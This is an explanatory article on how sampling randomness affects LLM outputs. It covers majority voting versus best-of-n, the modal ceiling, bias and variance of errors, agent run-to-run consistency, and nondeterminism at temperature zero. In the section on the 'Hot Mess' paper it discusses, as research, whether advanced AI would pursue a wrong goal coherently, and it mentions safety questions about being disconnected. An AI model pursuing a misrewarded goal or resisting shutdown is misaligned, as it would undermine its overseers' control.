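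Majority voting selects the decision the model makes most often, whereas best-of-n selects the one a scorer rates highest. If a model makes the right decision in 30% of attempts and the wrong one in 70%, best-of-ten with an accurate scorer selects the right decision 97% of the time, but a majority vote over 25 attempts does so only about 2% of the time.

### Two options

If the model picks option A with probability p and the system takes an odd number n of independent votes, A wins with probability

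P(A wins) = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n. The table shows the result for p = 0.6. The last column is the log-odds of a single attempt divided by the log-odds of the vote, so a single attempt has an effective temperature of 1.

| Votes | A wins | Log-odds | Effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
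| 25 | 0.85 | 1.71 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 3.85 | 0.105 |

For the factory's purchasing system with a τ of $10 and no standing preference, p = 0.6 corresponds to a saving of about $4. With 25 votes, the system responds to that saving as if its τ were about $2.40. If the system breaks ties at random, adding a vote to an odd number makes no difference, so two votes give exactly the same probabilities as one, and 26 the same as 25.

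The vote acts on all of the model's log-odds, including the standing preference b. If a single attempt is equally likely to choose either supplier, so is a majority vote, however many attempts it includes. So if supplier B has to be $20 cheaper to make a single attempt evenly split, it also has to be $20 cheaper to make a vote among a thousand attempts evenly split. Voting makes the system respond more sharply to price, but it also makes its favouritism more consistent.

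### Why one temperature can't describe a vote

Near an even split, a majority vote over n attempts multiplies the log-odds by about √(2n/π). Suppose a single attempt picks A with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ is small. Its log-odds are then about 4δ. A's share of the n votes has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), so the normal approximation gives A a winning probability of about 1/2 + δ√(2n/π), and log-odds of about 4δ√(2n/π). The multiplier is about 4 for 25 attempts and 8 for 101. Because it grows with the square root of n, cutting the effective temperature to a tenth takes about 157 attempts, and cutting it to a hundredth takes about 15,700.

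The multiplier is larger away from an even split. With 25 votes, it is 4.2 at p = 0.6, 7.1 at p = 0.9 and 9.7 at p = 0.99. B needs at least 13 votes to win, so when B is rare, its chance of winning is roughly proportional to (1 − p)^13 and the multiplier approaches 13. The effective temperature of the 25-vote system therefore falls from about 0.25 for close decisions to less than 0.1 for very clear ones.

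A temperature, by contrast, divides the log-odds by the same number at every p. An experimenter who fitted a single τ to a voting system's close decisions would overestimate how often it gets the easy ones wrong.

### More than two answers

When a question has many possible answers, the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not a majority. A correct answer that the model gives 30% of the time can still win reliably if the wrong answers are scattered. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, prove that K independent votes return the modal answer, the one the model gives most often, with probability at least

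1 − (|A| − 1) exp(−Kγ² / 2)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, and γ is the modal answer's probability minus the runner-up's. The proof compares the modal answer with one rival at a time, scoring each vote +1 for the modal answer, −1 for the rival and 0 for anything else. The expected score per vote is at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent bounded terms falls far below its expected value, so the probability that the total score is zero or less is at most exp(−Kγ²/2). Adding up this probability over the |A| − 1 rivals gives the bound.

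Suppose the modal answer has a probability of 0.3 and ten others have 0.07 each, so that its lead γ is 0.23. With 201 votes, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of returning the modal answer. The bound is cautious, and a normal approximation suggests that about 50 votes are enough. The number of votes needed grows with 1/γ², so a lead of 0.023 would need about a hundred times as many.

The proof holds whether or not the modal answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.25, one wrong answer has 0.35, and the other attempts give answers that hardly ever repeat. A vote over 10 attempts is right about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for a single attempt, because the scattered answers rarely win. But accuracy falls back to about a quarter with 25 attempts, about a tenth with 100, and less than 1% with 400. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that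 accuracy improves steadily with the number of samples, but this is true only when the modal answer is correct.

### The modal ceiling

As attempts are added, the accuracy of voting over a set of questions approaches the share whose modal answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling and compare it with coverage, the share of questions for which at least one attempt is correct. Coverage keeps rising with more attempts, but a system can benefit from this only if something can recognise the correct attempt.

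To measure the gap, they analysed published answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, which had attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times at a temperature of 0.8. About 27% of single attempts were right. Voting raised this to 45% by about 64 attempts, after which more attempts barely helped, while coverage reached 88%. So for more than 40% of the problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but a different answer won the vote.

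Voting succeeded in these results largely because the model's wrong answers were scattered. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but on which the right answer was still more common than any single wrong one.

Voting levels off at a higher accuracy for stronger models on easier questions. On GSM8K, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, voting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 77% to 87% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 93% to 97%, although both models produced at least one correct answer to every problem.

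### When voting hurts most questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted a question as harmed by voting if a majority vote of 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single attempt. He sampled 64 answers at a temperature of 0.7 to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, which have four options each. Voting harmed 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Before analysing 151 of the questions, he had registered a prediction that voting would harm at least a third of them.

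Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. If it is correct 40% of the time and the right answer is its most common one, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 60 points. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many small losses. The share of questions harmed is a poor guide to total accuracy, but it matters to someone who repeatedly asks the kind of question that voting makes worse.

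These were hard questions for small models that don't reason at length, and Llama did barely better than the 25% it would get by guessing. The percentages shouldn't be applied to current frontier models, but the mechanism is the same for any model whose most common answer is wrong.

Agreement among attempts can help a user decide whether to trust the vote, but not with every model. Bahuguna found that when at least three quarters of Qwen's attempts agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%. Using agreement among eight attempts to decide whether to stop or go on to 64 saved computation but didn't improve accuracy over always taking 64 votes.

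The probability of the final token didn't help either. When one of Qwen's attempts disagreed with the most common answer, the odds of its chosen option letter over the next most likely letter were still typically more than 700 million to one. Nearly all of the randomness came from the text sampled earlier, which makes this an extreme case of the pivot token problem.

### What independence means for one model

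People often treat agreement between attempts like agreement between independent witnesses. The attempts are independent in one sense. With the model, prompt and settings fixed, the software draws each answer using fresh random numbers, so one result doesn't affect the next. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions with the same small Llama model and found a correlation of only about 0.0007 between attempts at a given problem, after removing the effect of the problem's difficulty.

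Majority voting reduces the errors that vary between attempts (variance) but not the errors the model tends to repeat (bias), because every attempt comes from the same model. If the model favors a wrong answer, even a thousand independent attempts can leave that answer with the most votes.

Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for majority voting. According to the theorem, a large jury will almost certainly be right if its members vote independently and each is right more than half the time. When the votes are a model's repeated attempts at a question, the model has to be right more than half the time on that question, and its average accuracy across questions can't show whether it is. A model with an average accuracy of 60% might have a 60% chance of being right on every question, in which case voting over many attempts will bring its accuracy close to 100%. But if it is always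 right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, voting will leave its accuracy at 60%.

Attempts do look correlated when a tester pools many questions, because two attempts at an easy question are usually both right and two at a hard one are usually both wrong. If ρ is this correlation, n attempts at one question are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations for estimating average accuracy. This can never exceed 1/ρ, which Bay and Yearick call the correlation ceiling. They found values of ρ between 0.4 and 0.6 for two Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems. Even 10,000 attempts at one problem therefore reveal only about as much about a model's average accuracy as single attempts at two new problems. This ceiling limits what a tester can learn, while the modal ceiling limits what a vote can achieve.

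Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine judge models had an average error correlation of about 0.39, which made their nine votes about as informative as two independent votes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

If attempts are independent draws from fixed probabilities, those probabilities alone should predict how strongly the attempts agree when the vote is wrong. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this using batches of 32 or 50 votes. For each batch in which a wrong answer won, they estimated the model's answer probabilities from other batches on the same question. They then simulated independent votes from those probabilities, kept the simulated batches in which a wrong answer also won, and compared the winning answer's average share of the vote in those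 batches with its share in the real batch.

| Models | Questions | Agreement reproduced by the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | GPQA Diamond | 81–93% |
| GPT-4.1 family | AIME (competition mathematics) | 59–78% |
| Five open models | GPQA Diamond | 100–101% |
| Five open models | AIME | 101–106% |

The values slightly above 100% came from estimating preferences on limited data, which the researchers confirmed with further simulations. For the open models, a fixed preference for a wrong answer was enough to explain the agreement, without assuming that one attempt influenced another. This is expected, because all the votes came from the same prompt and settings.

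The shortfall for GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret. Its answers came from an earlier study in which 53 people each wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have varied between batches. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for such variation, their simulation produced even more agreement than the real AIME answers showed. They caution that the answers from the two groups of models were collected differently, so the comparison can't show that GPT-4.1 makes a different kind of error.

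They conclude that agreement is evidence of correctness but doesn't guarantee it. In the GPT-4.1 data, batches with high agreement were right only 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, prompt and questions.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers agree more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, taking eight samples per question on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, the probability of a match rose from 65% to 77%.

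Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the attempts were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. Across all eight models in the study, voting on competition mathematics removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

Althoubi also tried giving more weight to attempts with higher apparent confidence. This was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. Weighting changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases.

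### Where voting helps

Majority voting can improve accuracy a lot when a model is often right but inconsistent. Dufour and colleagues compared the majority vote over 50 answers from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, with a single greedy answer. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | One greedy answer | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.1% |
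| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 49.8% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% |

A weak model may assign too little probability to the right answers for voting to help. With voting, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct classified no more than 6.9% of chemical reactions correctly at any temperature tested. Always naming the most common class would have scored 31.9%.

Very strong models have little to gain from voting. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, had each model answer 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times. Six larger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of questions, and voting raised their accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Two small models were this consistent on only 35% and 45% of questions, and gained 3.9 and 4.9 points. For the smaller of the two, voting corrected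 98 wrong first answers but replaced 58 correct ones with wrong ones.

Ku describes the larger models' errors as deterministic, meaning that they usually recur in all five attempts. That doesn't fit his results for GPT-5. Its first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and voting corrected 18 of them, nearly two thirds, without making any correct answers wrong. The gain in accuracy looks small because GPT-5 was already right 97.3% of the time.

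When the majority vote is wrong, a scorer can correct it only if the right answer is among the attempts. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from recent mathematics contests and collected 16 attempts at each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one attempt was right 87.7% of the time, so a perfect scorer could have added only 9.3 percentage points. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 attempts had the right answer.

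They then collected eight more answers and replaced the original winner if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the result, as expected if the new answers came from the same probabilities as the old ones. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. Requiring at least six of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Requiring only five corrected 2.8 but introduced 0.7.

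Adding a stronger model's answers to the vote could also improve a weaker model's results, but there was little reason to include the weaker model's answers. Combining answers from the weakest of the three models with those from either of the others did worse than a vote among the stronger model's eight answers alone.

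## Long reasoning and chains of actions

When a model reasons or acts in steps, each choice depends on the earlier ones. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent may take dozens of actions before it finishes a task. A long chain can make the final result more or less random than the individual choices.

When steps can't be undone, their randomness adds up. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps, each step goes right with probability 0.99 regardless of the others, and any mistake ruins the task. The agent finishes the task in 0.99^100 of runs, or about 37%. The outcome of one step has an entropy of 0.056 nats, while the outcome of the whole task has an entropy of 0.66 nats, close to the maximum for two outcomes. Someone who tested any single step would think the agent was almost deterministic. To finish the task 99% of the time, the agent would have to get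 each step right with probability 0.9999, which doubles the log-odds of each step from 4.6 to 9.2. If those log-odds came entirely from a response to value, the effective temperature of each step would have to halve.

Steps that check earlier ones make the whole chain more likely to succeed. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the success rate rises from 37% to 90%.

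A simple model shows how strongly the result depends on correction. Let x be how far a run has drifted from the average run. Each step multiplies the existing drift by a and adds fresh noise with variance σ². After n steps, the variance between runs is

σ² (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(n−1)))

| Effect of each step on earlier drift | a | Variance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of it | 0.9 | 5.3σ² |
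| Leaves it alone | 1 | 100σ² |
| Enlarges it by a twentieth | 1.05 | about 170,000σ² |

In the first row, the last few steps account for most of the variance, because later steps smooth away the noise from earlier ones. In the third row, the first 20 steps account for about 86% of the variance. A coding agent might behave like this if it opened a different file at the start and then pursued a different theory of the bug. So although reasoning models have few plausible next tokens at each step, an occasional unusual token can still change the result.

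Self-correction makes a model's runs converge, but not necessarily on the right answer. If its checks rely on the same misconception in every run, they will steer them all towards the same mistake.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error repeats in every run and how much differs between runs. They call the first part bias and the second part variance:

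error = bias² + variance

Their main measure, "error incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time, and it approaches 1 when almost all of the error comes from differences between runs.

The simplest version they used, based on the Brier score, treats an answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the option the model picked and 0 for the rest. The error is the average squared distance between the model's lists and the correct list. The squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average list and the correct one, and the variance is the average squared distance of individual lists from that average. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the error is 2(1 − p), the squared bias is 2(1 − p)², and the variance is 2p(1 − p). The variance's share of the error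 is therefore p, the model's accuracy.

| Right answer | Wrong answers | Error | Variance | Variance share | Choice entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | one, at 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 90% | one, at 10% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 10% | one, at 90% | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 10% | three, at 30% each | 1.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.31 |

The models in the second and third rows are equally random, but variance makes up 90% of the error in one and 10% in the other. The model in the first row is the least random of the four but has the highest variance share. Error incoherence therefore describes only the errors a model makes, and can't replace choice entropy as a measure of how random the model is.

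### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about matters such as being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples for each question or task. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three samples with each set, so the variance includes the effect of the examples as well as sampling randomness. The main results for the closed models come from prompts that asked for a probability for each option instead of a single letter.

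The researchers sorted the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, or the software repairs by the number of actions, and divided them into equal groups. The variance share rose with length for every model. On SWE-bench, it rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started with the lowest share. The evidence is less complete for the multiple-choice safety questions, because the researchers plotted only the sets of questions that showed a noticeable trend.

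Some of the safety questions were open-ended, with no correct answer against which to measure bias. Hägele and colleagues converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. With a few exceptions, the answers varied more on questions where the models reasoned longer. This result is more direct evidence of randomness because it is based on the amount of variation rather than a share of error.

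Models reason longer on harder questions, so sorting by length also sorts by difficulty. To separate the two, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts had a much higher variance share but about the same accuracy. The same was true of software repairs with more actions than usual.

This comparison still can't prove that length causes the variation. The LessWrong post *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* points out that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one. That would be a property of the question, not the model. A model may also write more because it is already undecided.

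Changing the reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons, is closer to an experiment on length. Larger budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself added the randomness, larger budgets should have increased the share. Hägele and colleagues suggest that models with larger budgets are better at backtracking and correcting themselves, but they couldn't confirm this. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning and found no clear relation to the variance share on GPQA. On MMLU, the share was higher when Qwen3 wrote "Wait" more often.

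### Larger models

The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the questions. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions their variance share also fell, as it would if the remaining errors were ones the model made every time. On the hardest questions the variance share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3's variance share did not rise on the hardest questions.

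They also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to the target, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. These models used greedy decoding, so the variance came from using 4,096 different starting points. The experiment shows that errors can build up over a long chain without sampling randomness, but it doesn't measure how much repeated runs from the same starting point would differ.

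A third piece of evidence is a small survey from 2023. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey recorded people's impressions and did not measure behaviour.

### Averaging several answers

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of E answers, with E up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if bias and variance each made up half of the error in single answers, averaging 32 answers would reduce variance's share of the error to about 3%.

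Suppose a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time. Over many samples, averaging approaches those probabilities but doesn't choose an answer, while a majority vote settles on the wrong one. Neither method suits an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file, because it can't go back and average that action with others.

### The dispute over what the study means

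Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, the user RobertM objected that this conclusion relied heavily on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have almost the highest possible error incoherence, because nearly all its error would come from variance, yet it would hardly ever fail. RobertM saw no reason to think such a model couldn't pursue a harmful goal effectively. RobertM also argued that error incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most experiments.

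One of the paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, replied in the comments on the post. He apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog article and revised it, but defended the paper. He considers the relation with model size complex and the relation with length extremely robust. He also thinks RobertM's imaginary model would be good to have, because its rare wrong goals would differ from run to run.

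RobertM is right about the measure, since a share of error doesn't measure how consistently a model acts when it succeeds. Sohl-Dickstein makes this distinction too. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relation between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. They acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, which hidden or open-ended goals don't provide. They believe that none of their tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more reliably.

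Another reply, *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that a single figure for incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

### Reasoning that repeats its mistakes

In a study of 74,944 samples from eight models, Althoubi found that two Qwen3 models' wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on. This seems to contradict the Hot Mess results. On 500 competition mathematics problems, two wrong answers by the 32-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 49% of the time with reasoning on and 30% with it off. The median increase across all ten comparisons was 13 percentage points.

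Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which could have distorted this comparison because a problem counted only if the model got it wrong at least twice in eight attempts. On the mathematics set, 117 problems met this condition for the smaller model without reasoning, but only 25 did with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems that met the condition in both modes. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 12 points. The individual estimates were uncertain, and several of the differences could have been zero, so the evidence comes from the consistent pattern across comparisons.

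Both studies can be right, partly because they measure different things. Suppose a model is right half the time without reasoning and spreads its errors evenly over five wrong answers. With reasoning, it would be right 80% of the time and give the same wrong answer the rest of the time.

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Variance | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Variance share | 0.70 | 0.80 |
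| Chance that two wrong answers match | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Choice entropy (nats) | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Reasoning has made this model much less random, and when it gets a question wrong, it now always gives the same wrong answer. The share of its error that comes from variance has still risen, because its bias has fallen even faster than its variance.

The studies also make different comparisons. Hägele and colleagues compared questions that led to long reasoning with questions that led to short reasoning, or longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Their models reasoned every time, whereas Althoubi switched reasoning on and off for the same questions. A hard question can produce both long reasoning and scattered answers, even if the model's answers would have been more scattered without reasoning. Hägele and colleagues came closest to Althoubi's comparison when they changed the reasoning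 budget, and there more reasoning usually made errors slightly more consistent.

Additional reasoning may eventually stop helping. Althoubi cites Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who forced models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally stop. The answers became more varied and less accurate.

### Agents that repeat their errors

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran a simple research agent on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The agent could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Mehta ran it at a temperature of 0.7, ten times per question with each of four models, and counted how many different sequences of actions it took.

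| Model | Action paths in ten runs | Accuracy of one run | Gain from 3 votes | Gain from 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% | +2.0 | +4.4 |

The gains were small in percentage points. Mehta attributes this to the number of systematic errors, which voting can't correct. Mehta counted a question as an error if the most common answer was wrong, and called the error consistent if the ten runs took at most two different action paths. By this count, 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's were consistent.

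The contrast between 61% and 25% mostly reflects Claude's greater consistency in general. Claude took at most two paths on 77.5% of all the questions, and Llama did so on 30.5%, so each model was somewhat less consistent when it was wrong than it was overall. Among the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent errors were actually correct answers in a form that the scoring software didn't recognise, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

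Mehta suggests that one bad early search can commit an agent to the wrong track for the rest of a run. This explains repeated errors only if the agent makes the same bad search each time. If the search varies, early commitment makes the runs diverge, as in the model of amplified drift. Both patterns appear in the results. Llama's runs had split by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right 72% of the time on questions where its runs split early and 86% of the time on the others.

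Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning that an answer might be wrong than as a way to choose an answer by vote. When the agent answered only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to between 87% and 88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but it answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy barely improved, to 73%, because its runs often agreed on a wrong answer.

All four models took more varied paths on longer tasks, but a model that took more steps than another didn't always vary more. On 50 software repairs, Gemini averaged 82 steps and Llama 28, yet Llama's step count varied more from run to run, relative to its average.

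### Measuring consistency

An agent can vary in several ways at once, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a separate measure for each. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0 in theory. With the five runs per task used in the study, even a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, because five tosses can't split evenly.

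Two further measures compare the paths that the runs took, one by how often each kind of action occurred and the other by the order of the actions. A fourth measures how much the cost, time and other resources varied between runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both tests. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

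Outcome consistency on GAIA typically rose or fell steadily with task difficulty, depending on the model. One might have expected it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, since agents would usually pass easy tasks and fail hard ones. For most models, resource use became less predictable on hard tasks.

### Removing the sampling randomness

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for all models except reasoning models, which didn't allow it and ran on the provider's default settings. For the other models, sampling can't explain the inconsistency. The researchers attribute it to causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Web pages and simulated customers may also respond differently in different runs.

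Mehta tested the effect of temperature directly, but with only 20 questions and five runs of each. The table shows the average number of different action paths.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

At temperature zero, Claude and Gemini repeated the same actions every time, but Llama still took more than two paths per question. Accuracy changed by no more than two points for any model. The figures for GPT-5 may not show the effect of temperature, because the service requires a temperature of 1 for that model, according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026).

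Even a tiny difference can make two runs diverge. In an example from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B attempted the same software repair twice at temperature zero. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens of reasoning, then followed different strategies, and only one succeeded. Across the agents in the study, runs typically diverged within the first few tokens under ordinary sampling and much later at temperature zero.

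Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed the rounding differences caused by processing several requests together. They tested agents that operate a computer through its screen on OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks. In ten attempts per task, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only 36%, so its results varied on about 42%.

If every run of a task had the same outcome, an agent would succeed in all of three runs as often as in a single run. The gap between these two rates, given in percentage points in the last column, therefore shows how much the outcomes still vary.

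| Model | Setting | One run succeeds | All three succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ordinary sampling | 32.9% | 22.2% | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Deterministic | 29.3% | 16.6% | 12.7 |
| OpenCUA | Ordinary sampling | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.1 |
| OpenCUA | Deterministic | 25.9% | 18.0% | 7.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 25.3% | 15.2% | 10.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Deterministic | 29.0% | 20.5% | 8.5 |

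Deterministic decoding made two of the agents more successful, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap for OpenCUA and less for UI-TARS. Qwen's success rate fell and its gap widened. Having each agent write a plan once and follow it in every run undid most of Qwen's loss but left Qwen no better than it was with ordinary sampling.

Most of the remaining variation must have come from the computer, since the model's choices were now fixed for any given screen. Agents can be sensitive even to cosmetic changes on the screen. In a separate test on stronger models, the researchers made such changes without affecting the task, and the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. Kimi K2.5, which had been less reliable to begin with, hardly changed.

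Ambiguous instructions also caused failures, because an agent may interpret a vague request in several reasonable ways, only one of which passes the test. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude and from 36% to 38% for Kimi. The researchers based the new wording on the grading scripts, so some of the gain may come from extra information about how the tasks were graded. Kimi's single-run success improved more than its repeated success, so the gap between them widened from 15 to 17 points.

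Agents may also choose a different plan each time, even when the instructions are clear. To reduce this variation, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task, extracted a plan and gave it to the agent for its next runs. After two rounds, GPT-5 completed 65% of tasks in all three runs, up from 58%, and Kimi completed 42%, up from 38%. Claude's rate fell from 67% to 63% after the first round and recovered to 66% after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans were incomplete because it often used code to carry out tasks, and the software that compared the runs had trouble detecting the code's effects.

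## Why temperature zero does not give the best choice

Developers who set the temperature to zero often want the model's best answer as well as consistency, but zero guarantees the best answer only if five assumptions hold. The model must produce the same text every time, choosing the most probable token at each step must produce the most probable text, and that text must contain the most probable answer. That answer must also be the most valuable one. If the system makes several attempts, it must lose nothing when they are all the same. Each of these assumptions can fail, and correcting one failure can make another worse.

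### The same request, different text

Even at temperature zero, rounding can make a model's output vary from run to run. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Many models run in a compact format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32 it can store only multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.02 and 20.05 would both become 20.

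*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), as quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the variation in a model's answers at temperature zero to the load on the server. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the software may add up the same numbers in a different order for a large batch than for a small one. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The paper disputes the common explanation that the variation arises because graphics chips do thousands of calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order, on the grounds that a model computing its next token usually performs no operation whose result depends on which calculation finishes first.

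*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. After the company's engineers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 runs matched. The change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

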